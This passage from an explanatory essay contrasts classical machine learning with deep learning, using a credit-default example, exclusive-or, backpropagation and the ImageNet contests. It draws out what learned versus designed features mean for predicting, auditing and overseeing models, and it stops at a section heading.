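# Deep learning and classical machine learning: how they differ and what the differences mean for oversight

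## How the two kinds of machine learning work and what oversight asks of them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to examples. Deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Most of the rest is called classical machine learning, a loose label that includes linear and logistic regression, decision trees, boosted trees and kernel methods. The main difference is that people choose the features, the quantities a final prediction is based on, in classical machine learning, while in deep learning the training process also sets the functions that compute them, usually from far more data. This difference affects oversight, the work of people or institutions who must predict, check, correct or stop what a model does.

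### A lender with a table of customers

In this example, a lender wants to estimate which of its credit-card customers will default. It has a table with one row for each of 10,000 past customers, about 3% of whom defaulted. Three columns give the features (card balance, annual income, and whether the customer is a student), and a fourth gives the label, 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The example's figures come from simulated data, in which balance predicts default more cleanly than it would at a real bank.

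A model here is a function that turns a customer's features into a probability of default. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. Training searches for the parameter values that minimize a loss, a measure of error, on the data in the table. For probabilities, the usual loss on one customer is −ln(p) if the customer defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability of default. A customer with p = 0.058 who repays adds 0.06 to the total loss. If the same customer defaults, they add 2.85, so confident mistakes affect training the most.

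A model with a low loss on the training table may still predict badly for new customers, because a flexible enough model can reproduce every label in the table, including those due to chance. Practitioners call this overfitting. The lender therefore keeps a second group of customers, whose outcomes it also knows, out of training and measures the finished model on them. The result on this held-out test set estimates the model's generalization, its performance on cases not used in training. The choice of measure matters, because a model that predicts repayment for everybody would be right about 97% of the time here and still be useless. The estimate also holds only for customers who resemble those in the test set.

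### Four classical methods

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁ × balance + b₂ × income + b₃ × student

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

On the lender's table, training gives b₀ = −10.869, b₁ = 0.00574 per dollar of balance, b₂ = 0.003 per thousand dollars of income, and b₃ = −0.6468 for students. For a student with a balance of $1,500 and an income of $40,000, the sum is −10.869 + 8.61 + 0.12 − 0.6468 = −2.786, and the predicted probability of default is 0.058. For a non-student with the same balance and income, the last term drops out and the probability is 0.105. If the lender cuts off credit above a 10% risk, the student keeps the card and the non-student loses it. The lender chooses that 10% cutoff, which is not part of the model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues,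 2021) makes the same point with a mushroom that nobody should eat even though a classifier rates it as 80% likely to be safe.

A decision tree sorts customers into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. Its prediction for everyone in a group is the share of training customers in that group who defaulted. The training procedure tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the split that gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size, and then repeats the search inside each group. One measure of impurity is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of defaulters. Suppose a group of 100 customers contains 10 defaulters, which gives an impurity of 0.18. Splitting it by account balance into 80 customers with 2 defaulters and 20 customers with 8 lowers the weighted average to 0.135. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without considering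 later ones. A small tree fits on a page, and a loan officer can follow it by hand. Trees can also be fragile. *Classical Machine Learning*, a survey of the older algorithms by Ezugwu, Ho and colleagues (2024), lists high sensitivity to variations in the training data among the weaknesses of early trees.

Boosted trees give up the single page for accuracy. The procedure starts with a prediction of zero for everybody, so that each customer's remaining error equals the label. It fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction λ of that tree's output to the running prediction, recomputes the errors and fits the next tree to what is left. After B rounds the model is a sum:

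f(x) = λf₁(x) + λf₂(x) + … + λf_B(x)

If the first tree puts a defaulter in a group with an average of 0.30 and λ is 0.1, the prediction for that customer rises from 0 to 0.03 and the error falls from 1 to 0.97. The steps are deliberately small, and λ is typically even smaller, at 0.01 or 0.001. For yes-or-no outcomes, practitioners usually add up the trees' outputs on the scale of z above and convert the total to a probability at the end. The sum may include hundreds or thousands of trees. Each tree is easy to read, but no diagram shows what they do together, so a classical model is not necessarily transparent.

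A kernel method predicts from similarity to the training examples. Its score for a customer x is

z = b + a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training customers, training sets the weights a, and k is a similarity function that people choose. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for two identical customers and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. Mathematically this is still a linear predictor, only on a larger set of features that nobody has to write out. With two input columns and k(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)², multiplying out the square yields six features: a constant, the two columns, their squares and their product, each up to a fixed factor. For the exponential similarity the set is infinite. In both cases the choice of k fixes the features before training begins. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine, places the boundary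 between two classes so as to leave the widest margin, and only the training examples on or inside the margin (or on the wrong side of it) keep a weight other than zero.

### A neural network

A neural network inserts one or more hidden layers between the table and the prediction. With one hidden layer the calculation is

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

z = w₂·h + b₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the customer's row, W₁ and w₂ hold weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The last two lines are logistic regression again, applied to h instead of the original columns. Zhang and colleagues describe the layers before the last as forming a representation and the last layer as a linear predictor on top of it. Without ReLU, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear function, however many layers it had.

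A rise in income from nothing to $50,000 probably improves a borrower's chance of repaying more than a rise from $1 million to $1.05 million, but in logistic regression on raw income, both rises change the sum z by the same amount. A hidden unit in a neural network can treat them differently by measuring how far income falls below $50,000. With income in thousands, the unit computes max(0, 50 − income), which gives 10 for a customer on $40,000 and 0 for every customer above $50,000. A loan officer could add this shortfall to the table by hand, as a new column for logistic regression to use. Training a network can produce the same column automatically, by adjusting one weight to −1 and one constant to 50. But it may not do so, and hidden units need not match any quantity that a loan officer would recognise.

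Training usually works by gradient descent. The weights begin at random values. At each step the training program calculates, for every parameter w, how the loss L would change if w moved slightly, and then shifts w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The small number η sets the step size. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute these derivatives for all layers in one backward pass, so every layer changes together in response to the same error. Gradient descent can also fit logistic regression, where the search can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and practitioners accept a good one without proof that it is the best.

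The lender's logistic regression has 4 parameters. A neural network with the same three inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units each has 67,073, which is tiny by the standards of deep learning.

### Where the line runs

The two kinds of machine learning overlap. Logistic regression is a neural network with no hidden layer, and Ezugwu and colleagues count the perceptron, an early neural network, among the classical methods. Zhang and colleagues concede that all machine learning arguably has several layers of computation, since some processing of features always comes first. They distinguish deep learning by the fact that training fits the operations in all the layers jointly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses far simpler models to reproduce several behaviours that people cite as peculiar to deep networks. For instance, a polynomial of degree 150 can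 fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data reasonably well, provided that training penalises the higher powers more heavily. He does regard representation learning as relatively distinctive of neural networks. If he is right, an overseer should look for the important differences mainly in the features and their consequences, and should be slow to attribute every odd result to depth.

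The two kinds cannot be separated by age either. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in the late 1950s. *Protostellar classification using supervised machine learning algorithms* (2018) traces logistic regression to 1958, the same year as one of Rosenblatt's papers. The chronology in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) begins with Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis in 1936 and puts classification and regression trees in 1984, backpropagation in 1986, boosting in 1990 and the support vector machine in 1995. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, is thus older than boosting and the support vector machine, two of the main classical methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, research on networks languished from about 1995 to 2005 because computation was expensive, data was scarce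 (a set of 60,000 handwritten digits was considered huge), and kernel methods and trees did better in many applications. The web, cheap sensors and graphics processors changed those conditions, and a deep network's win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest made the change clear to the whole field.

### What oversight needs

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes human oversight as observing and interpreting a system's operation and interfering in it. A person needs to know certain things about the model to do this well. The three that matter most for comparing classical and deep learning are how predictable the model's successes and failures are, what it depends on in its data, and how far an outsider can audit it.

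Predictability is the extent to which someone can anticipate how well and how safely a model will perform, ideally in each case and before it runs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a simple formula with that single input can predict them. Another's depend on fog. For two of the six, any pattern is much harder to capture, if it exists at all. Although the success rates are the same, the systems with predictable failures are more useful to an overseer, who can keep a car that fails in fog off the road on foggy days. The same applies to the lender. If its model errs mostly on customers with short credit histories, a loan officer can take those cases, but if the errors could fall anywhere, the officer would have to check every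 case to catch them.

Predicting a system's failures is different from explaining them. When a delivery robot loses a parcel, an explanation afterwards may satisfy the customer, but control depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the loss. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues on these grounds that predictability should take priority over performance. That seems right where a person can step in for the doubtful cases, but less obvious where nobody can and each additional error does harm. Forecasts of where a model will fail are also generally based on its past failures, so, like the model, they may be wrong on unfamiliar cases.

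Knowing what a model depends on means knowing which properties of the input change its output and which training examples made it respond to those properties. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. The association may be real in the training data, but once the lender acts on it, applicants will buy Oxfords without any change in their finances, and the predictions will lose their value. Testing the model on held-out data from the old customers would not reveal this problem, but an overseer who knew that the predictions depended on footwear would foresee it.

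Even in a model with four parameters, a coefficient can be misread. When student status is the only feature, logistic regression on the lender's table gives students a 4.3% probability of default and other customers 2.9%, with a coefficient of +0.405 for students. When balance and income are included, that coefficient is −0.647. Both coefficients are correct. Students carry larger balances on average, and customers with larger balances default more often, but students are less likely to default than other customers with the same balance and income. Although both formulas are fully visible, a reader would be wrong to take either coefficient as the effect of being a student regardless of which other features are in the model.

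Auditability is the extent to which someone other than the developer can establish how a model was made, why it gives its outputs and where it fails. Bank supervisors already call for this kind of independent check in their guidance on models. An auditor of the lender needs the training table, a record of the choices made in development, the parameters, and fresh cases on which to test the model. Anyone with these can recompute the logistic regression's 0.058 on a pocket calculator, and a computer can recompute the output of the 67,073-parameter network just as exactly. But the auditor can print the value of every hidden unit in the network and still not know what any of them measures. Auditability also depends on openness about how the model was made. If a lender publishes its four coefficients and keeps the training table secret, anyone can read the model, but no outsider can establish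 whether the defaults recorded in the table took place.

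## Features designed by people and features learned from data

Training sets the weights of a network's hidden units, and nobody specifies what each unit is for. A problem with only two inputs can show how units acquire their functions.

Suppose the lender wants to flag unusual card purchases and has two yes-or-no columns, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 if the customer lives abroad, and x₂ is 1 if the purchase takes place abroad. The purchases worth checking are those where exactly one column is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

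### Exclusive-or

A linear rule computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and flags the purchase if the result is above zero. To compute exclusive-or, its weights would have to meet four conditions:

- b ≤ 0, so that (0, 0) passes
- w₁ + b > 0, so that the rule flags (1, 0)
- w₂ + b > 0, so that the rule flags (0, 1)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that (1, 1) passes

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no linear rule on x₁ and x₂ works, however much data the lender collects. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025), a recap of a standard textbook, illustrates this geometrically. The two cases to flag lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Logistic regression has the same limit, since a cutoff on its probability is a cutoff on a linear sum.

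A person can remove the obstacle by adding a third column, the product x₁·x₂, which is 1 only if the customer lives abroad and the purchase takes place abroad. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is linear in the three features, then equals the right answer in all four cases. The kernel (1 + x·x′)² also includes this product among its six features, so a kernel method with this kernel can compute exclusive-or too. In both cases somebody decided before training that products of columns might matter. With 100 columns there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and most of them will be useless.

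A neural network can do the same job with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | x₁·x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On these inputs, h₁ counts how many of the two columns are 1, and h₂ equals the product that a person would have added. *Chapter 11* of an online university course on neural networks describes the hidden layer as a change of coordinates. In the coordinates h₁ and h₂, the two cases to flag both fall at (1, 0) and the others at (0, 0) and (2, 1), so a straight line now separates them. According to *Chapter 8* of the same course, the failure of single-layer networks on exclusive-or helped cause a slump in funding and interest that lasted from about 1969 to 1986. A hidden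 layer written by hand, like the one above, has no advantage over a column written by hand, so researchers needed a way to find the hidden units automatically.

### Finding hidden units from errors

Backpropagation filled that gap. Several research groups discovered it independently, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it famous. The lender's table contains the right output for each purchase but no right values for h₁ and h₂, so backpropagation works out, for every hidden unit, whether a higher or lower value would have reduced the error at the output.

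In this example, the network above has one wrong weight, so its output z is h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ − 2h₂. The training program processes the record of a customer who lives and buys abroad, for whom the right answer y is 0. The loss is L = ½(z − y)², chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. The program runs the network forwards and stores the values: h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and z = 1.
2. It computes the derivative of the loss at the output, z − y = 1. The output is too high by 1.
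3. For each output weight, it multiplies this error by the value of the hidden unit behind the weight. That gives 2 for the weight on h₁ and 1 for the weight on h₂.
4. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the error by the unit's output weight. That gives 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, so a lower h₁ or a higher h₂ would have helped. ReLU passes this number on if the unit is above zero, as both are here, and otherwise replaces it with zero.
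5. For each weight leading into a hidden unit, it multiplies the unit's number by the input on that connection. Both inputs are 1, so the derivatives are 1 for the weights into h₁ and −1 for the weights into h₂. The constants inside the units get the same values.
6. It moves every parameter a little against its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, the output weights go from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1, the weights into h₁ from 1 to 0.9, and those into h₂ from 1 to 1.1. The constants go from 0 to −0.1 and from −1 to −0.9.

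The output for the same purchase is now 0.8 × 1.7 − 1.1 × 1.3 = −0.07, which is almost right. But for a customer who lives abroad and buys at home, the output has fallen from 1, which was correct, to 0.42. Because each example changes the shared weights in its own direction, training goes through all the examples many times, until the total loss stops falling. In a network with more layers, the program works backward, repeating steps 4 and 5 for each layer with the numbers it has just computed for the layer above.

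If the random starting weights leave both hidden units at zero for all four kinds of purchase, every derivative in this small network is zero and training never changes the weights. Training can also succeed in a way that nobody expected. The formula ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) also computes exclusive-or, but its hidden units measure different things. One responds to customers abroad who buy at home, and the other to customers at home who buy abroad. Both networks have a loss of zero, so the loss can't be used to choose between them, and the result depends on the starting weights.

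In the abstract of their paper, Rumelhart and colleagues say that hidden units come to represent important features of the task, and that this ability to create new features distinguishes backpropagation from the older training procedure for perceptrons. But the results in the 1980s disappointed many people, especially in networks with many layers. For most of the next two decades, people who wanted a computer to recognise objects in photographs designed the features by hand.

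### One photograph before 2012

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs. No single pixel is evidence of a leopard, so adding products of pixel values as new columns is hopeless. As Zhang and colleagues point out, practitioners never gave raw pixels to classical models. They first put each photograph through a sequence of feature extractors. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the strongest of these pipelines in enough detail to follow a photograph of a leopard through it.

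The pipeline starts with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe published in its standard form in 2004. The program doubles the size of the photograph and covers it with overlapping square patches, one every 3 pixels, at seven different scales. It divides each patch into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell. This gives a descriptor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch, in which the edge of a dark spot on pale fur shows up clearly. People chose the grid, the eight directions and the use of brightness, and SIFT has no parameters that are set by training.

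Next, the program takes the square root of each number in the descriptor. It then compresses the descriptor from 128 numbers to 80 by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. People chose the number 80. The computer fitted the directions to descriptors from the training photographs, without using the labels.

The leopard is now a pile of thousands of descriptors, and a classifier needs a single list of fixed length. Fisher vector coding supplies one. Beforehand, the program sorts descriptors from the training photographs into 256 overlapping clusters, which serve as a rough vocabulary of kinds of patch. (The clusters are the components of a Gaussian mixture model.) This step uses no labels either. For the leopard, the program then records how the descriptors near each cluster k differ from the cluster's average:

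u_k = 1/(N√π_k) × Σᵢ qᵢₖ (xᵢ − μ_k)/σ_k

Here N is the number of descriptors, xᵢ is one of them, and qᵢₖ is how strongly it belongs to cluster k. The cluster has average μ_k, spread σ_k and overall share π_k. If the leopard's patches near cluster k have stronger contrast in one direction than is usual for that cluster, the matching entry of u_k is positive. A similar formula with squared differences gives a second set of numbers, for a total of 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960. These numbers don't include where the patches were in the photograph. To add some of that information, the program repeats the calculation for three strips and four quarters of the photograph and joins the results to those for the whole, which makes 8 × 40,960 = 327,680 numbers.

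The last stage is a linear support vector machine for each category, which multiplies each of the 327,680 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Training fits these weights to the labels. The labels affect no other stage, apart from one setting that the researchers chose by testing on held-out photographs. If the classifier mistakes the leopard for a house cat, the correction changes the support vector machine but leaves SIFT as Lowe designed it.

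Researchers improved such pipelines by refining the details. On the test that Chatfield and colleagues used, doubling the number of clusters raised the score by about 1 point out of 100. Attaching each patch's position to its descriptor worked as well as using the strips and quarters, and shortened the list to 41,984 numbers. Zhang and colleagues recall that papers proposing new feature extractors were a prominent genre, and that vision researchers thought better features or slightly cleaner data mattered far more than the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues consider that belief justified by the results at the time.

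### The same photograph in the 2012 network

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network directly on pixels. The only preparation was to shrink each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels, cut out the central square, and subtract the average value over the training set from each pixel.

The network, which later writers call AlexNet, is convolutional. In their slides on the work, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that each hidden unit in such a network applies the same small linear filter to its own part of the input. A filter is a small grid of weights. The program slides it across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products. The filter [1, −1], for example, detects vertical edges because it gives 0 where two neighbouring pixels are equal,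 1 where white changes to black from left to right, and −1 where black changes to white.

A person can write that filter by hand, and training can also find it. Zhang and colleagues started with two random weights and reached [1.05, −0.92] after ten steps of gradient descent. The task was easy because they trained the filter to reproduce the output of the hand-written one. A filter inside a deep network has no such target, and training adjusts its weights only according to how they affect the network's error in naming the object, which backpropagation calculates.

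The leopard's pixels first meet 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and high and covering the three colours. Each filter produces a map of where in the photograph its pattern occurs. After ReLU, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the maps smaller and less sensitive to exact position. A second layer applies 256 filters to these maps, so that it responds to arrangements of the first layer's patterns. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 filters. Two layers of 4,096 units then combine information from the whole photograph, and a last layer computes a score z for each of 1,000 categories. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

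p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₁₀₀₀))

The last layer is logistic regression extended to 1,000 categories, with 4,096 learned features as its input. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct category. If the network mistakes the leopard for a house cat, the correction adjusts all 60 million parameters, including the weights of the first 96 filters. Training went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

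People still made many choices based on what they knew about photographs and training, but they did not specify what a filter should detect. The team set the number of layers and the number and size of the filters, and lowered the step size by hand whenever progress stalled. Using convolution built in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of a photograph is worth detecting everywhere. To limit overfitting, the team trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048 and trained the network to give a leopard the same label whether it faced left or right. They also varied the colours slightly and used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step.

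### The ImageNet contests

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web, sorted into categories that correspond to English nouns. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) records the entries and their results. The figures below are for entries that used only the supplied training photographs.

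| Contest entry | Training photographs | Features | Classifier | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 1,261,406 | SIFT and a texture descriptor, with two coding methods | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 winner | 1,229,413 | Compressed Fisher vectors | Linear support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 winner | 1,281,167 | Learned by a convolutional network | Last layer of the network | 16.4% |
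| 2012 runner-up | 1,281,167 | Fisher vectors and a related coding | Linear classifiers | 26.2% |

The error rates usually quoted for 2012 are 15.3% for the winner and 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% comes from averaging seven networks, two of which Krizhevsky and colleagues had first trained on a larger ImageNet release of 15 million photographs. Five networks trained only on the contest's photographs reached the 16.4% in the table, and a single one reached 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so 16.4% against 26.2% is the fairer comparison. With 100,000 test photographs, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

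Comparisons between years are less exact, because the organisers changed some of the categories and in 2012 replaced 90 with breeds of dog. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested their network on the photographs from the 2010 contest. Its top-5 error was 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published before theirs, which used Fisher vectors. The network's depth contributed to this result. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error on its first guess by about 2 points, although each convolutional layer held at most 1% of the parameters.

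Learned features had succeeded before the 2012 result. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues had already reported the best published results on three smaller image benchmarks, using feature extractors that they describe as neither carefully designed nor pre-wired. ImageNet was larger and required a different kind of human work. Paid workers on the web voted on whether each candidate photograph matched its label. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test photographs by hand and found five wrong labels. In an epilogue written some years after the contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues call this labelled collection the essential missing ingredient.

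By 2014, all the leading entrants in the ImageNet competition used convolutional networks, and the winning error rate had fallen to 6.7%. Learned features have dominated image recognition since.

### A comparison with the same classifier

Contest entries differ in many ways at once, so the cause of the 2012 result was uncertain. Part of the gap may have come from the crops and mirror images, which a Fisher vector pipeline could use just as well. Chatfield and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of about 10,000 photographs and 20 kinds of object. They took the values of a trained network's last hidden layer as features, computed Fisher vectors for the same photographs, and trained the same type of linear support vector machine on each. They measured performance by mean average precision, which would be 100 if, for every kind of object, the classifier ranked all the photographs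 containing it above all the others.

Using crops and mirror images raised the Fisher vectors' score from 65.4 to 68.0 and the network features' score from 77.0 to 79.9, leaving the gap at about 12 points. Colour did not explain the gap either, since a network trained and tested on grey photographs still scored 77.0. The learned features were also far more compact. A version of the network with only 128 units in its last hidden layer scored 78.6, while the best Fisher vectors contained about 84,000 numbers. Adding the Fisher vectors to the features of one of the stronger networks left its score at 80.1, so the designed features added almost nothing that the classifier could use.

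Chatfield and colleagues had first trained the network on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, whereas the Fisher vector pipeline was trained on only the roughly 5,000 training photographs of the smaller benchmark. The 12-point difference therefore reflects both the learned features and the much larger amount of labelled data used to learn them. SIFT has nothing to fit, so it could not have used the extra labels, though the later stages of the pipeline might have benefited from them. Both approaches had the same labelled training set in the test on the 2010 contest photographs, which partly addresses this problem. Together, the two comparisons make a strong case that learned features were better for recognising objects when labelled photographs were plentiful. They cannot show that no designed feature would ever have caught up, a question on which mathematicians have since proved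 theorems.

### What the learned layers detect

The first layer of the 2012 network is the easiest to examine because its filters apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that most of the 96 filters respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and direction, and others respond to blobs of colour. Zhang and colleagues note that these filters resemble ones people had designed earlier. SIFT also measures changes in brightness by direction, so in this respect the learned features are similar to the designed ones.

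The filters also showed a pattern that nobody had planned. To fit the network into memory, the team had split it between two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. The 48 filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour, while the 48 on the other became largely colour-specific. This split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights. The team attributes it to the restricted connections between the processors.

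Deeper layers take their input from other layers, so their weights do not form a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues examined the last hidden layer by looking for training photographs that produced nearly the same 4,096 values as a given test photograph. For a dog or an elephant, they found other dogs or elephants in various poses, even though the pixels were generally not similar. This is good evidence that the layer groups photographs by what they show, but it does not establish what any single unit measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the higher layers might represent eyes, noses or blades of grass. Researchers have since developed methods for studying individual units and combinations of them.

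### Meaning and authorship

The first consequence for an overseer is that learned features don't come with documentation. A designed feature has an author and a written definition. Anyone who reads the definition of SIFT can predict, before running a test, that a classifier built on SIFT alone will confuse two objects that differ only in colour. Chatfield and colleagues could deal with that weakness by adding colour measurements, which also had a definition. Nobody could have looked up which filters in the 2012 network would ignore colour. The team found out by training the network and inspecting it.

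In a prologue to the later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The objection was badly wrong as a forecast of accuracy but largely right about what a trained network provides, because a network can recognise leopards even if its makers learn nothing from it about how to do so.

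A designed feature can have an exact definition and still be hard to interpret. Each of the 327,680 numbers in the Fisher vector pipeline has an exact formula, but few people could say in ordinary words what the 200,000th one means, and the clusters used to compute it came from data. A definition also specifies only what a feature computes, and doesn't establish that the feature is a sound basis for a decision. For example, a lender could define exactly which shoes count as Oxfords, but wearing them would still be a poor reason to approve a loan.

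Researchers can work out what a learned feature represents after training, as they did for the first 96 filters. But they have to do this for each network, and may have to repeat it after retraining, because another run can solve the same problem with different hidden units. Knowledge about SIFT, by contrast, applies to every system that uses the same version of it. A network's developers remain responsible for its data, design and use, but they did not write its features and may know no more about them than an outsider. If an examiner asks why the lender's model contains a column for income below $50,000, the loan officer who added it can give a reason, but if a hidden unit computes the same quantity, someone must first discover that it does.

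## What learned features can do that fixed features cannot

A loan officer could have added a column for how far an income falls below $50,000, so learning this feature in a hidden unit only saved the officer some work. Whether learned features can do more than any fixed list is partly a mathematical question, and answering it requires exact definitions of "fixed" and "learned".

### Fixed and adaptive features

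Wilson points out that most models can be written in one form:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features computed from the input x, also called basis functions, and training sets only the weights w. In logistic regression, φ returns the table's own columns and a constant. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)² and two columns, it returns six features. A neural network has a different form:

f(x) = w · φ(x, v)

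The extra symbol v stands for the weights of the hidden layers, and training sets both v and w. A classical φ may have one or two settings, such as γ in the exponential similarity function, but v can contain millions of numbers, which together determine what every feature measures.

Learning features does not make neural networks more flexible than kernel methods. A kernel method with the exponential similarity function can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, and Wilson notes that some kernel methods are more flexible than any network that would fit in a computer's memory. But flexibility only means that good weights exist, regardless of how many examples it takes to find them.

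That number depends heavily on which cases the model treats as similar. Every φ implies a similarity function, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Suppose the lender's table has 100 yes-or-no columns, of which only x₁ and x₂ matter. If the other 98 are random, two customers differ in about 49 of them, which adds 49 to the squared distance between them. The two columns that matter add at most 2. The exponential similarity function therefore depends mainly on irrelevant columns, and the lender needs far more customers for those differences to average out. A network can learn weights of zero for the 98 irrelevant columns, so that any two customers with the same x₁ and x₂ have identical features. The hidden layer that solved exclusive-or even gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same values, although they differ in both columns.

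Wilson's example is predicting the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two people at the same angle may have very different pixels, so the distance between pixels is a poor measure of how similar the angles are. Pixel distance works well enough for a new face at 60 degrees if the training set has many faces at 59 and 61. A network that has learned to place faces with similar angles close together can predict 60 degrees from training faces at quite different angles.

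### Networks that barely change their features

Some neural networks act like kernel methods even though training is free to change every layer. Let θ stand for all the parameters of a network and θ₀ for their random starting values. As long as θ stays close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter at the start. That list depends on the input and the starting weights, but not on any label. If the approximation holds until training ends, the list acts as φ(x), the change θ − θ₀ acts as w, and the network is a linear predictor on fixed features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. The matching similarity function, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is known as the neural tangent kernel.

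Very wide networks can be lazy because each weight needs to move very little. Suppose the output is the sum of N hidden units, each with a value of about 1 and its own output weight, divided by √N. To raise the output by 1, each output weight needs to move by only 1/√N if they all move together. That is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million. The weights inside the units also move less as N grows, so the network can fit its training data while every unit computes almost what it did at the start. If the sum is divided by N instead, each output weight has to move by about 1 however wide the network is, and the features change.

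Width alone does not cause laziness. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number, because tiny parameter changes can then fit the data. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes Yang and Hu's maximal-update parameterization, a choice of scales under which even an infinitely wide network learns features.

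Lazy networks tend to predict worse than networks that learn features. Chizat and colleagues generated data in 100 dimensions from a small network with three hidden units and trained larger networks on it. The error on new cases rose as the training became lazier. Deep convolutional networks for image recognition also lost accuracy when the team made them lazy, and ended up doing no better than some classical linear methods. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found a similar weakness in judging whether two symbols are the same or different. Networks that learned features reached the best possible accuracy after training on enough symbols, while lazy ones relied on statistical associations that took much more data to learn.

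Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) conclude in their review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. In the feature-learning regime, which they also call rich, the similarity function changes during training to suit the task. The lazy and feature-learning regimes may be less distinct than their names suggest. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that each hidden unit in a very wide network hardly changes during training, but the change in the last hidden layer as a whole does not vanish.

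The distinction matters for oversight because an overseer can calculate a lazy network's similarity function before the network is trained on any labels. In a network that learns features, the similarity function depends on the training labels, so nobody can inspect it until after training.

### Barzilai's theorem

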